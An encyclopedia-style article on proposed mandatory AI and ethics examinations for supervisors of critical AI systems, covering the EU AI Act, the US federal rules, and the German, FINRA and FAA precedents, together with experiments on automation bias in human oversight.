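# Required AI and ethics examinations for people who supervise critical AI systems

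## What is being proposed, and how it is meant to work

Required AI and ethics examinations are a proposed form of occupational regulation. People would have to take courses in AI and ethics, and pass an examination on both, before they could run or oversee a consequential AI system. The idea borrows from medicine, aviation and law, where practitioners prove their competence before the public has to rely on it. Most AI rules apply to the systems or the companies that sell them, while this one would apply to individuals.

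The examinations would be for supervisors, meaning people whom an organisation assigns to watch an AI system in use, with authority to correct, override or stop it, or to direct others who do. The rule would apply only to critical AI systems, whose failure could cause death, serious injury, large financial loss or serious harm to people's rights. A doctor who signs off the findings of scan-reading software and a benefits officer who can reverse an automated refusal are both supervisors in this sense. Neither needs to be able to write software, which partly explains why it is hard to specify what they should know.

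In its full form, the scheme would require would-be supervisors to take courses in AI and in ethics, then sit a graded examination. An examining body would set a pass mark, the lowest score that counts as competent, and candidates who scored below it would not be allowed to supervise. Senior supervisors, who direct others or decide whether a system stays in service, would have to meet a higher standard, perhaps a higher pass mark, a harder paper or a longer record of practice. A legislature or an employer would have to enforce the result.

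Nobody appears to have published a proposal with all of these parts, but partial versions exist. One is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Leadership Training Act*, a 2023 bill that would have required the federal government's personnel agency to provide AI training for federal managers and supervisors. Senator Braun, one of its backers, argued in Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose training program for federal officials on AI risks and rewards* (2023) that government leaders had to keep up with the technology's benefits and risks. But the bill's purpose was training, and the supervisors it covered were people who manage staff, whether or not they oversee an AI system.

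Two research papers deal more directly with people who supervise AI systems. *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (2025) reports three pilot studies of ethics exercises for human overseers. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses how to check whether oversight meets the EU AI Act, which requires competent human oversight of high-risk systems. Neither paper treats supervisors as candidates for a credential.

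### Whom the main proposals cover

The "AI Driver's Licence" would be mandatory for anyone who wanted to use an advanced AI system, defined as one in the EU AI Act's high-risk category. The company deploying the system would have to check that users held the licence, and both users and companies would face penalties for ignoring the rule. The course and examination together would take roughly five to twelve hours, and would probably be online and inexpensive. An international body such as ISO, which writes technical standards, would set the requirements, independent organisations would issue the licences, and governments would audit those organisations.

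There would be one class of licence for everybody, because types of AI model change so fast that a separate class for one type, like the lorry licence, might soon match no model in use. The licence would last for life, although the proposal acknowledges that new capabilities might justify an expiry date. This version is the closest in form to the full scheme because it specifies a course length and an examination. But it differs in aiming mainly to prevent misuse by the people using the AI, and it sets no separate standard for senior staff.

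A 2023 TIME essay uses the American armed forces as its model. Depending on the task, service members complete courses, apprenticeships and oral examinations before they may drive a ship or fire a weapon. The qualification reflects how complex and lethal the system is and how much its user may decide alone. Units must also qualify, so an aircraft carrier and its air wing must jointly demonstrate that they can operate. Even an officer qualified to release weapons must ask the ship's captain for permission before launching certain types.

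Applied to AI, this would mean qualified users, qualified organisations, and a set of decisions reserved for specifically authorised people. For some work, such as designing biological agents, each user would also have a personal number so that courts and professional bodies could trace misuse. The essay leaves the content of the courses to pilot schemes in different places. Unusually, it does not require the captain to have scored higher than the officer on anything. The captain has the authority to say no, and examinations alone do not create that authority.

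Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, focuses on the engineers who build AI. Her paper *Setting a Higher Bar* (2023) proposed making it illegal to build AI without a licence, with academic requirements, a binding code of conduct, and penalties up to loss of the licence. She leaves the licensing body to decide whether to require an examination. In a longer article in the *Washington University Law Review*, Sharma limits the licence to commercial products, which exempts research laboratories and open-source volunteers. She also observes that very few AI degrees make safety, security or ethics compulsory, and wants that to change. Tiers of licence might come later, much as nurse practitioners now do work that only physicians once did.

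Jacob Turner, a barrister, and Tristan Goodman, an AI policy specialist, made a similar case in the Law Gazette and added a way to decide who would be covered. UK financial regulation covers individuals by function, whatever their job title or degree, and Turner and Goodman would do the same for anyone who develops AI systems for pay. A rule for supervisors could also go by function, since supervisors' job titles vary at least as much.

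A proposal from BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT (formerly the British Computer Society), would cover technologists more broadly. Its *Living with AI and emerging technologies* recommends that everyone in a high-stakes IT role, especially in AI, be a registered professional who meets independent standards of ethics, accountability and competence. The background was the Post Office Horizon scandal, in which prosecutors relied on computer-generated evidence against sub-postmasters. In Futurescot, Rashik Parmar, then BCS's chief executive, compared the idea to the register of doctors, from which a regulator can strike people off.

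BCS's *Trustworthy Technology* (2025) proposes making professional registration a condition of every public-sector technology role, including contract roles, starting with lead and senior staff. High-impact roles would include work on automated decisions about access to essential services, on sensitive personal data, and on critical infrastructure. BCS's *Advancing standards, skills and careers across the AI community* extends this aim to private operators of critical infrastructure. BCS wants independent assessment against professional criteria but does not prescribe an examination. In a YouGov poll of 2,202 UK adults, 82% agreed that professionals in high-impact AI roles should have to hold chartered or registered status. BCS commissioned the poll and keeps the register it recommends, and the figure measures only public support for the idea.

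Suppose a hospital uses software to decide which emergency patients a doctor sees first. Sharma's licence would apply to the engineers who trained the model, BCS's register to the technical staff who procure and run it, and the AI Driver's Licence to every nurse who opens the program. Military-style qualification would test the nurse and the department, and might allow only a named consultant to override the ranking. The full scheme would examine whoever is responsible for monitoring and correcting the software, and would examine that person's chief more rigorously.

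### Training, certification, registration and licence

These proposals use several terms for what a supervisor would need, and the terms have different consequences. Training is instruction, whether or not anyone checks what people learned. One example is a workplace fire-safety session, which staff attend and usually nobody fails.

Certification adds a judgement that a person has reached a certain level. A university may require a certificate in French, for example, but people can speak French without one. Similar credentials are already being developed for AI. Poireault (2026), in *First ISC2 AI Security Certification Expected for Early 2027*, reports that ISC2, a cybersecurity association, is seeking 3,000 volunteers to sit a pilot examination.

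Registration means being listed by a body that can also remove people from its list. A patient can look up a doctor on the medical register and see that the doctor is answerable to someone. The IST, a British professional body, has kept registers of AI practitioners since October 2023, with three levels of increasing responsibility and autonomy. Registrants accept a code of conduct and revalidate every year. The registers are voluntary, so they do not prevent an unregistered person from doing the same job.

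A licence is legal permission to do a kind of work, and doing that work without one is unlawful, as with driving. The categories can overlap in one profession (a British doctor needs both a place on the register and a licence to practise), and an employer can turn a weaker credential into a barrier by requiring it. BCS's hiring rule would do this in the public sector, so a technologist who lost registration could no longer work there but could use the same skills at a private firm. The full examination scheme could be either a hiring requirement of this kind or a licence. If it were a licence, people who failed would have to find a different occupation, rather than just a different employer.

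### Four routes from credential to safety

A credential could make a critical AI system safer by teaching the supervisor something, keeping unfit people out of the post, giving the supervisor something to lose, or giving the supervisor standing to refuse an unsafe order. These mechanisms depend on different assumptions, and a scheme could do well on one and badly on the rest.

The most familiar way an exam requirement could improve supervision is by teaching. TIME gives the example of a lawyer who uses ChatGPT to prepare a legal brief without fully understanding the tool. A course can help only if ignorance causes at least some failures. It won't fix errors that supervisors miss because they have ten seconds per case. The course also has to cover what the job requires, and supervisors have to remember it through long stretches in which nothing goes wrong, then use it to challenge a machine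 that is usually right. They also need a display that reveals the error and enough time to act on it. The goal is vague, too. The EU AI Act calls for overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, but *How to Test for Compliance* points out that it is still hard to define when an overseer has recognised it.

Screening could work even if the course taught nobody anything. Suppose 1,000 people apply, and 100 of them would make dangerous supervisors. If the examination fails 70 of those 100 and 90 of the 900 capable candidates, 840 people pass. Of those, 30 are dangerous, so the dangerous share falls from 10% to under 4%. But 90 of the 160 rejected candidates would have done the job well.

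The benefit depends on how well scores predict later performance at work, which examiners call predictive validity. It also depends on where the pass mark is set, and on whether it was chosen for safety or to keep out competitors, a common complaint about licensing boards. Enough candidates must pass to fill the posts, because an empty post may leave a system unwatched. Employers must also be prevented from giving the same work to unexamined people under another job title. An examination detects ignorance much better than malice, so TIME's essay calls for vetting alongside training. The AI Driver's Licence leaves out background checks on grounds of cost, delay and public acceptance.

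The prospect of losing a credential gives people an incentive to follow the standards after they pass the examination. Sharma argues that engineers will stay well within the standards because ignoring them would put their livelihoods at risk. In the medical model she describes, a colleague or a member of the public complains, a board investigates, and serious cases go to a formal hearing with a right of appeal. Sanctions range from censure, fines and compulsory retraining to suspension and revocation. The AI Driver's Licence, which is valid for life, would create this incentive only if some authority could revoke it.

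For the threat to work on supervisors, failures have to come to light, which requires records of what the system displayed and what the supervisor did. The board must be able to trace a failure to a person who could have prevented it, and must have the money and the will to act. The penalty must also be serious, and removal from a voluntary list matters little if employers never consult the list. The threat must also improve supervisors' conduct, since a frightened supervisor may conceal a near miss or shut down a sound system at every doubt. Sharma's remedy for engineers is a professional standard of care, under which a court would ask other experts whether the conduct was accepted practice and would not infer fault from a bad outcome alone. Supervisors would need a comparable body of accepted practice before such a standard gave them much protection.

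Standing to refuse protects supervisors against their employers. In Sharma's comparison, a hospital cannot order a physician to see twice as many patients if the pace would force them into malpractice, and a licensed engineer could likewise cite professional standards to refuse a deadline that left no time for safety checks. A supervisor might refuse to keep a faulty system running, or to approve cases faster than anyone can read them.

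BCS has survey evidence for pairing registration with protected channels for whistleblowers. In August 2023, 1,304 of its members answered a survey, and 19% said they had faced an ethical challenge at work in the past year, while 12% were unsure. Of those who described their employer's response, 41% had received no support. Within that group, 13% reported threats of dismissal, disciplinary action or leaving their roles. Members chose whether to reply, so the percentages may not hold for the whole profession.

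A credential would strengthen supervisors who object to an order only if the professional standard were specific enough that the order plainly breached it, and only if they could refuse without losing their jobs. Certification alone offers little protection, since the employer can lawfully replace a certified objector with an uncertified colleague. A licence requirement would prevent that, but it would help only if other licence-holders also refused. The higher standard for senior staff could help too, because a manager who has passed a harder version of the same examination at least knows the rule that the order would break. But the order may come from an executive who supervises no AI system and so never sits the examination. To address this, BCS would make chief executives and governing boards share accountability, whether or not they have technical training.

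## Which supervisors would be covered, and what the law requires now

An examination requirement must specify who has to take the exam. This is harder for AI than for driving or surgery, because the people who supervise AI systems do very different jobs.

### What supervision means in four jobs

A radiologist who reads scans with AI software supervises it one decision at a time. The software marks a possible tumour, and the radiologist looks at the same image, agrees or disagrees, and signs the report. The radiologist is giving a second opinion on a case they could have judged alone. Medical training supplies most of the knowledge needed. The rest is specific to the product, such as which patients the manufacturer tested it on and which tumours it tends to miss. But hospitals also use AI to monitor patients and rank referrals, so a rule for every clinician who can overrule a program might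 soon cover most of the profession.

A remote operator of driverless vehicles may pay little attention to any one vehicle until it stops and sends a request. If a lorry is blocking the lane, for example, the operator looks at the camera images and approves a way round it. In some services the operator can also steer the vehicle remotely. The job is to handle exceptions, often quickly and without having seen what the vehicle was doing a minute earlier. Driving skill helps, but the operator also has to judge a street through cameras and a connection that may lag.

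A rule limited to AI systems in use would not require a credential for an engineer who runs the training of a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time. The engineer monitors the error rate, looks for hardware faults and odd test results, and can pause the run or return to an earlier saved version. A mistake may do no harm until the company releases the model months later. But developers also train models by having them practise tasks on computers, and a model that can run commands could cause damage before its release.

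The fourth job is managing software agents, which are AI programs that carry out multi-step tasks, such as writing and testing code, with little direction. Anthropic, an AI developer, reported about 30,000 agents running at once on one internal platform in September 2026. One person would need about 500 hours to spend a minute on each. The manager of such a group therefore has to supervise by setting permissions, sampling finished work, responding to alarms and deciding when to shut everything down. Other AI systems may do much of the checking, and then the manager also has to know when not to rely on their results.

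An examination that suited all four people would have to be very general. It could cover how models fail, automation bias and how to report a fault, but it could not test whether the radiologist knows a particular scanner or the remote operator can read a particular junction. Separate examinations would fit the work better, but an examining body would have to write one for each kind of system and keep it current.

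A legislature could decide who is covered by listing dangerous uses of AI, by including anyone who can override or stop a system, or by creating a named post that every company must fill. A list is clear, but it leaves out new uses until the legislature amends it. A definition based on the power to override covers new uses, but it includes the nurse who can silence an alarm as well as the director who can withdraw the whole system. A named post gives the regulator one identifiable person to examine, but the company could leave everyone else unexamined.

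### The EU AI Act: design, staffing and literacy

The EU AI Act uses lists to identify high-risk AI systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and biometric identification. Annex I lists EU product laws, and an AI system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product covered by one of those laws. Whether someone counts as an overseer therefore depends on the system they work with, not on their job title.

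In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) narrowed the Act's definition of a safety component. Software whose only purpose is convenience, user assistance or better performance no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A program that shortens queues for a lift would probably fall outside the definition, while one that detects a hand in the lift door would fall inside. The provider is the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name. It determines the system's intended purpose, so it has some influence over whether the Act requires anyone to oversee the system.

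For systems that do count as high-risk, Article 14 is mainly a design rule. The provider must build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, the people who do the overseeing must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
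- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret that output correctly, with whatever interpretation tools are available;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

An examination could test fairly directly whether supervisors understand a system's limits and can interpret its output. Awareness of automation bias is harder to test, as *How to Test for Compliance* pointed out. The power to override or stop a system hardly depends on knowledge at all. A radiologist with a perfect score still cannot overrule the software if the hospital disciplines people for slowing the queue, and a remote operator cannot stop a vehicle safely if its designers provided no way to do so.

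The law also qualifies the five abilities with the phrase "as appropriate and proportionate". Oversight must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. Providers can build the safeguards into the product or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to carry out, so a radiologist could have different oversight tasks for similar scan-reading software from two companies. Supervisors would need training on each product after a general course.

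Article 14 mentions the qualifications of individual people only once. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. But EU or national lawmakers may lift the two-person requirement if they consider it disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match could lead to someone being detained.

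Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024) reproduces this wording from the Official Journal. This is the closest the Act comes to the examination scheme, and it goes further than the scheme by also requiring authority and support.

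The Act does not define "necessary competence", though one of its explanatory recitals says that it includes an adequate level of AI literacy. Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A hospital could therefore meet the requirement with an examination, a week beside an experienced colleague, or a doctor's existing qualifications plus an hour of training from the vendor, as long as it could defend the choice to a regulator. EU legislators have since added Article 26 to the subjects on which the Commission must issue guidelines, and those guidelines could make the standard more precise. Article 26 does not displace deployers' duties under other EU or national laws, such as a requirement to hold a professional licence.

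Article 4 covers far more people, because it applies to staff who deal with any AI system, high-risk or not. From February 2025 it required providers and deployers to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy", in the words of the European Commission's *Article 4*. It never required a test, but "a sufficient level" implied some threshold, and a cautious employer could have used examination results to show that staff had reached it.

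The new Article 4 took effect on 27 July 2026. Employers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". They still have to consider what their staff already know, where the system will be used and whom it will affect. Under a new sentence in the article, they do not have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". According to the preamble of the European Union regulation, the main reasons for the change were that a stringent duty would not suit every type of provider and deployer, and that the old duty created an extra compliance burden, particularly for smaller firms.

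A pass mark is a specific level that an individual has to reach, so the new wording moves away from an examined standard. An employer could run a good course, see a third of the staff fail the final test, and still comply. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026), from a training platform that welcomed the change, says that taking some action on literacy remains mandatory. The amendment also gives public bodies more of the work, requiring the Commission to publish practical examples and a board of national representatives to recommend common objectives. The preamble suggests frameworks they might use, including one for citizens in general and another for primary and secondary schools, neither of which was written for someone overseeing a medical device.

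The amending regulation did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, so the requirement that overseers of high-risk systems be competent remains. The argument for weakening Article 4 was that it applied too broadly. A café that uses AI to plan shifts does not need staff with certified knowledge of machine learning, and few advocates of examinations would disagree. That argument is much weaker against an examination for the smaller group who oversee critical systems.

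The high-risk duties, including Articles 14 and 26, will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the products covered by Annex I. Legislators postponed them from August 2026 and August 2027 respectively because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. A hospital may have to meet both dates, since software that ranks emergency patients comes under Annex III, while scan-reading software will usually be high-risk as a medical device under Annex I.

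Older systems may be exempt for longer. If a provider lawfully put a system on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly, and later copies of the same type and model share that exemption. Even so, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. In 2029, two radiologists at different private clinics could therefore do identical work, but the competence requirement would cover only one of them because the other's clinic uses an older model of software.

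Of the four jobs, the radiologist's fits the Act best. The driverless-vehicle operator's fits badly because motor vehicles belong to a group of products to which Articles 14 and 26 do not directly apply. The European Union plans to add requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15 to the separate laws on those products over time. These include the design rule in Article 14 but not the staffing rule in Article 26. Machinery joined the group in 2026, and the provisions that machinery law must reflect also leave out Article 26. Unless other laws cover staffing, a factory robot might have to be easy to oversee without anyone having to show that its overseer is competent.

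The engineer training a frontier model falls outside Article 14, which concerns oversight while a system is in use. For the manager of agents, whether the high-risk duties apply depends on what the agents do. The duties would apply if the agents screen job applicants, but generally not if they write ordinary business software, however many there are. The 2026 amendment mentions agentic AI, but in a list of codes describing what product-assessment bodies are qualified to assess.

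### The American rule for federal agencies

In the United States, a federal rule on training AI operators already exists, but it binds only government agencies. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that directs how agencies are run, issued it in April 2025 as part of memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). The memorandum sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect such things as rights, health, safety or access to credit and housing. A radiologist in a federal veterans' hospital could be covered, while a radiologist using the same software in a private hospital would not be.

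The memorandum lists fifteen categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including patient diagnosis and the movement of vehicles that could seriously injure people. An agency that disagrees about a particular use must put its reasons in writing. It cannot avoid the rule by having an employee approve each decision, because a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

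For these uses, agencies must ensure "sufficient and periodic training, assessment, and oversight for operators of AI" so that operators can interpret the output, act on it and manage the risks. Training should be specific to the system and to how the agency uses it, and each agency decides how often to repeat it. This avoids the weakness of a general examination, since a border officer and a benefits clerk would each learn about the tools they use.

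Because it requires "assessment", the memorandum comes closer to requiring an examination than Article 4 of the EU Act does. But OMB set no pass mark, named no examining body and attached no consequence to an operator's poor result. One agency might accept a ten-question quiz while another requires a day of simulated cases. The training clause also does not cover everyone with power over a system. An official must sign to accept the risk of each high-impact use, but the memorandum does not require that official to take a course or a test first.

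Agencies had a year, until 3 April 2026, to document that they were following the minimum practices, and they must stop using high-impact AI that does not comply. In principle, an agency that fails to train a system's operators has to switch the system off. However, small, short pilot projects are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The officer can also waive a requirement for a particular system on the ground that meeting it would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must review each waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and, where the law allows, publish a summary. The memorandum does not cover AI that forms part of a national security system.

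OMB also recognised that a person cannot always approve an action before it happens. An automatic safety mechanism that must act at once to prevent harm, for example, cannot wait for a human. The agency must still decide who is accountable and what oversight is appropriate. The operator then mostly reviews what the machine has already done, and would need training in investigating incidents more than in reacting quickly.

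No later memorandum appears to have replaced these rules. OMB's list still included M-25-21 in July 2026 and had no successor on how agencies use AI. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (December 2025) covers contracts for buying large language models. It required agencies to create a way for users to report outputs that breach the government's principles on unbiased AI, and it expires after two years unless OMB decides otherwise.

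### Road vehicles and trading algorithms

Some industry regulators have gone further and specified who may supervise. Germany's Road Traffic Act has allowed driverless vehicles in approved operating areas since 2021, provided that a natural person serves as the vehicle's *Technische Aufsicht*, or technical supervisor. That person must be able to switch off the autonomous driving function from outside the vehicle and approve manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes when it cannot continue by itself.

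Under the German definition, the technical supervisor handles exceptions. The supervisor does not have to watch the whole journey, because the vehicle must be able to stop safely on its own. When it does, the supervisor contacts the passengers and takes whatever steps road safety requires. The supervisor approves proposed manoeuvres but leaves the steering to the vehicle, so the important skill is judging whether a proposal is safe.

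A German ordinance of 2022 sets supervisors' qualifications, which include an engineering degree or a recognised technician's qualification in a relevant field. The manufacturer must also offer training on how the vehicle works and on the supervisor's tasks. Germany relies mainly on a credential earned before applying, and has no special state examination in supervising driverless vehicles. The credential is simple to check, but an engineering degree is better evidence that someone understands a sensor fault than that they can predict what a cyclist will do. The requirement may also exclude capable people, such as an experienced bus driver or traffic controller who can judge traffic very well but has no technical qualification.

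American securities regulation defines the covered group by the work people do. FINRA, the industry body that regulates brokerage firms under government oversight, extended its registration rules to algorithmic trading in January 2017. A firm must register anyone primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic trading strategy in shares and certain related securities, and anyone who supervises or directs that work day to day. These people must pass the Series 57 examination for securities traders, even if they never place trades.

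FINRA kept the group manageable by limiting which software and which people the rule covers. A program that only passes complete orders to an exchange does not count as an algorithmic strategy, and a junior programmer who writes code to someone else's specification does not have to register just for that work. These limits leave firms some discretion over who is "primarily responsible". They also show that a regulator can write a workable rule based on what people do, as Turner and Goodman proposed for AI developers, without requiring the entire technology department to take an exam.

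The Series 57 exam covers trading practices, market rules and trade reporting, and hardly touches software engineering. FINRA wanted the people responsible for trading algorithms to know the rules that apply to their orders. A developer can pass without showing they can find a bug that repeatedly sends the same order. FINRA's rule also focuses on the people who design and change a trading strategy, so it is a closer precedent for examining engineers than for examining people who monitor a finished system. Managers at brokerage firms must take additional exams.

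### Drones: examining the pilot or authorising the company

American drone regulation contains both approaches. Part 107, the federal rules for most commercial flights by small drones, requires individual remote pilots to pass a test and then hold a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The test has 60 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as airspace, weather and regulations, and the pass mark is 70%. Certified pilots keep their knowledge current with online training every two years. A certified pilot must command each flight and normally has to keep the drone in sight.

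The FAA proposed Part 108 in August 2025 for routine drone flights beyond the operator's view, such as parcel deliveries and long power-line inspections. The rule would place most of the responsibility on the company. *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes two supervisory roles. An operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety, security and compliance, and flight coordinators would directly oversee the aircraft where the operation needs them. Both would need suitable knowledge and training, but not an FAA pilot's certificate.

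Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained*, from a company that sells courses to drone pilots, quotes the FAA's description of the operations supervisor as the "final authority" on safe and secure operation. Supervisors could qualify through training, experience or expertise, and the operating company would have to make sure that they were properly qualified. Some might need particular permits or certificates, depending on the operation. Pilot Institute compares the flight coordinator to a traditional pilot in command, but the coordinator would not need the certificate that pilots must now pass an exam to get.

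*Beyond Line of Sight*, a paper from the Washington policy institute CSIS, attributes the change to how companies now run drone programmes. A delivery firm makes thousands of similar flights with shared software, maintenance and procedures, and whoever is on shift has little control over faults in any of these. A company approved by the FAA could fly in many kinds of environment without seeking permission each time, under safety requirements that become stricter as the risk increases. The same reasoning applies to the manager of 30,000 software agents, whose safety record would depend heavily on permissions and alarms that other people had built.

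It applies less well to decisions that still depend on one person's judgement. A company has an interest in keeping training short because it loses a day's deliveries for every extra day of training, and an outside examination limits how much it can cut. The quality of company-run training can also vary widely, and outsiders may not notice until there is an accident. An authority could examine flight coordinators and also hold the company responsible, and the FAA's proposal to drop the certificate does not show that the two are incompatible.

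The FAA published its proposal for Part 108 nearly a year late. Harrison (2026), in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, reported that the FAA sent the final version to the White House's regulatory review office on 10 July 2026, with its contents still confidential. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* describes it as still under review, with a statutory deadline of 7 December 2026. AVweb also mentions a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office, which found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

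Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Transportation Department, which oversees the FAA, explained the more recent delay at an industry event. He said the department had wanted a full discussion about "locking ourselves into technology", as FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* reports. Officials feared that detailed rules would soon prevent companies from using newer equipment, and they did not want to protect established firms from competitors. A long government shutdown and a reopened consultation on tracking and detection technology also took time. The department's concerns are reasons for caution about equipment standards, though an examination syllabus tied to today's equipment would have a similar problem.

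Meachum said the published proposal was "very much what's coming". If so, the final rule will probably keep the shift in responsibility from pilot to company. The FAA could then revoke the company's permission to fly after a serious mistake, but the flight coordinator would have no pilot's certificate to revoke.

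## What training changes in how people supervise AI

European and American rules require supervisors to be competent or trained, but they don't specify what a course should teach them to do. Psychologists have studied versions of that question since the 1990s, mostly in simulated cockpits and control rooms. Their experiments suggest that training prevents some mistakes but hardly affects others.

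### Noticing, interpreting, deciding and intervening

Suppose hospital software places a patient with an unusual heart condition near the bottom of the emergency queue. The nurse overseeing the software has to notice that the ranking looks odd, interpret the symptoms and the software's score, decide whether to overrule the ranking, and move the patient up before his condition worsens. If any of these steps fails, the mistake won't be corrected in time.

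Knowledge helps most with interpretation. A nurse who has learned that the software performs badly on rare heart conditions has a reason to distrust this score. Knowledge also helps with the decision if the course taught a clear rule, such as never leaving a patient with chest pain below a certain rank. But a nurse who understands the software perfectly can still fail to look, because attention depends on workload and on what the screen displays. Intervening depends on having the time and authority to do so.

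*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the experimental research, concludes that people monitor automation too little when manual tasks compete for their attention. Both experts and beginners do this, and simple practice does not fix it.

A course that improves only one step of supervision may have a limited effect. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a nurse notices half of the software's serious mistakes, interprets 80% of those correctly, decides to overrule 90% of those she understands, and acts in time on 90% of those. She prevents about 32% of the serious mistakes (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9). A course that taught her to interpret every mistake she noticed correctly would raise this to just over 40%. A clearer screen or lighter workload that let her notice three-quarters of the mistakes would raise it to about 49% without any teaching.

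*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sorts the conditions for effective oversight into human, technical and organisational factors. Training affects the human factors, but it cannot change the displays supervisors use or the time they have. The paper warns that an organisation may create an illusion of human control if it makes people responsible for harm they have no power to prevent.

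### Wrong advice and missed problems

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice from a machine without checking it, or despite evidence against it. For example, scan-reading software marks a harmless scar as a tumour, and a radiologist who would have dismissed the scar without the software orders a biopsy. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when the software does not mark a real tumour and the radiologist misses it too.

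Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an experiment that measured both errors. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft, using a joystick to follow a target while they watched gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an automated aid that announced these events. The researchers told those students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map never would.

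The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions. Students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although the correct reading was on the same screen, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

These students underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing about 82% when it was about 94%. Knowing that a machine makes mistakes, which any introductory AI course would teach, evidently gave them little protection. Students who made more errors were also more likely to agree that the aid let them off-load responsibility for watching the gauges and the map, though this correlation does not show which came first.

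The aid still improved performance overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89% of events, compared with 84% for students without it. An employer who tracked only overall accuracy could easily overlook the new errors, which occurred in the few cases where a person was the only safeguard.

### Warning people about the bias

Skitka's next experiment tested whether instruction could help. It used the same flight task with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. One group received the usual instructions, which explained that they could check the aid against the gauges and map. Another was told that they must check. A third group also had a lesson on automation bias, which covered people's tendency to rely too much on such aids, the two errors that result, and ways to avoid them. Half the crews also saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid.

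The lesson on bias reduced commission errors. Students who had it followed 2.59 of the six pieces of bad advice on average, compared with 3.84 for the group with the usual instructions and 3.31 for the group told to check. That is about a third fewer than with the usual instructions, but these students still followed more than 40% of the bad advice. Neither the lesson nor being told to check changed the number of omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same pattern in *Automation bias and errors* in 2000.

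One possible reason for the difference is that wrong advice arrives as a message, which can remind people of the lesson and prompt them to look at the gauge before obeying. When the aid misses a problem, no message appears, so people can catch the problem only if they keep checking through long stretches in which they find nothing.

The "Verify" prompt made no measurable difference, and neither did a second crew member. The result for pairs casts doubt on rules such as the EU's requirement that two people confirm a biometric match. But Skitka's pairs shared a screen, only the pilot pressed the buttons, and the co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to do. Two officers who judge a match separately, without seeing each other's answers, might do better.

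Each combination of crew size, instruction and prompt had only eight crews, so the experiment could have missed modest benefits. The students also used the lesson almost immediately, whereas a supervisor might need it a year later. *Complacency and bias* goes further than these results in concluding that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That is fair if "prevent" means "eliminate", but an emergency department would still gain a lot if its staff followed bad advice a third less often.

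### Practising on failures

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared warning trainees about failures with giving them practice on failures. The researchers, at the Berlin Institute of Technology, recruited 24 engineering students and later excluded one for not following the procedure. The students learned to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair.

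All the students heard that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. The aid worked perfectly throughout training for half of them. For the other half, it stayed silent during two of the ten training faults, and the experimenters gave these students feedback on which faults they had detected.

In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% overlooked that fault, compared with 18.2% of those who had practised on failures. The students with practice had also looked up information roughly a third more often while everything seemed normal.

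The gap had almost disappeared by the next time the system missed a fault, when 22.2% of the warned group and 18.2% of the practised group overlooked it. The warned group had apparently learned from a single failure on the job what the others had learned in training. In a hospital, however, that failure might injure a patient, so it is much better for it to happen in a simulator.

The practice did not help the students spot wrong advice. When the aid gave a false diagnosis at the end of the test, 74% of them followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. The same laboratory had the opposite result in an earlier experiment, where trainees who had practised on false diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but were no more watchful when the aid was silent. People seem to become wary only of the function they have seen fail, so Bahner and colleagues recommend practising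 on failures of every function.

That recommendation would be hard to follow for AI systems. A radiologist would need to practise on tumours that the software missed, harmless spots that it marked and, if the product also ranks patients, wrong rankings. The manufacturer's next update could also add a function that can fail in new ways.

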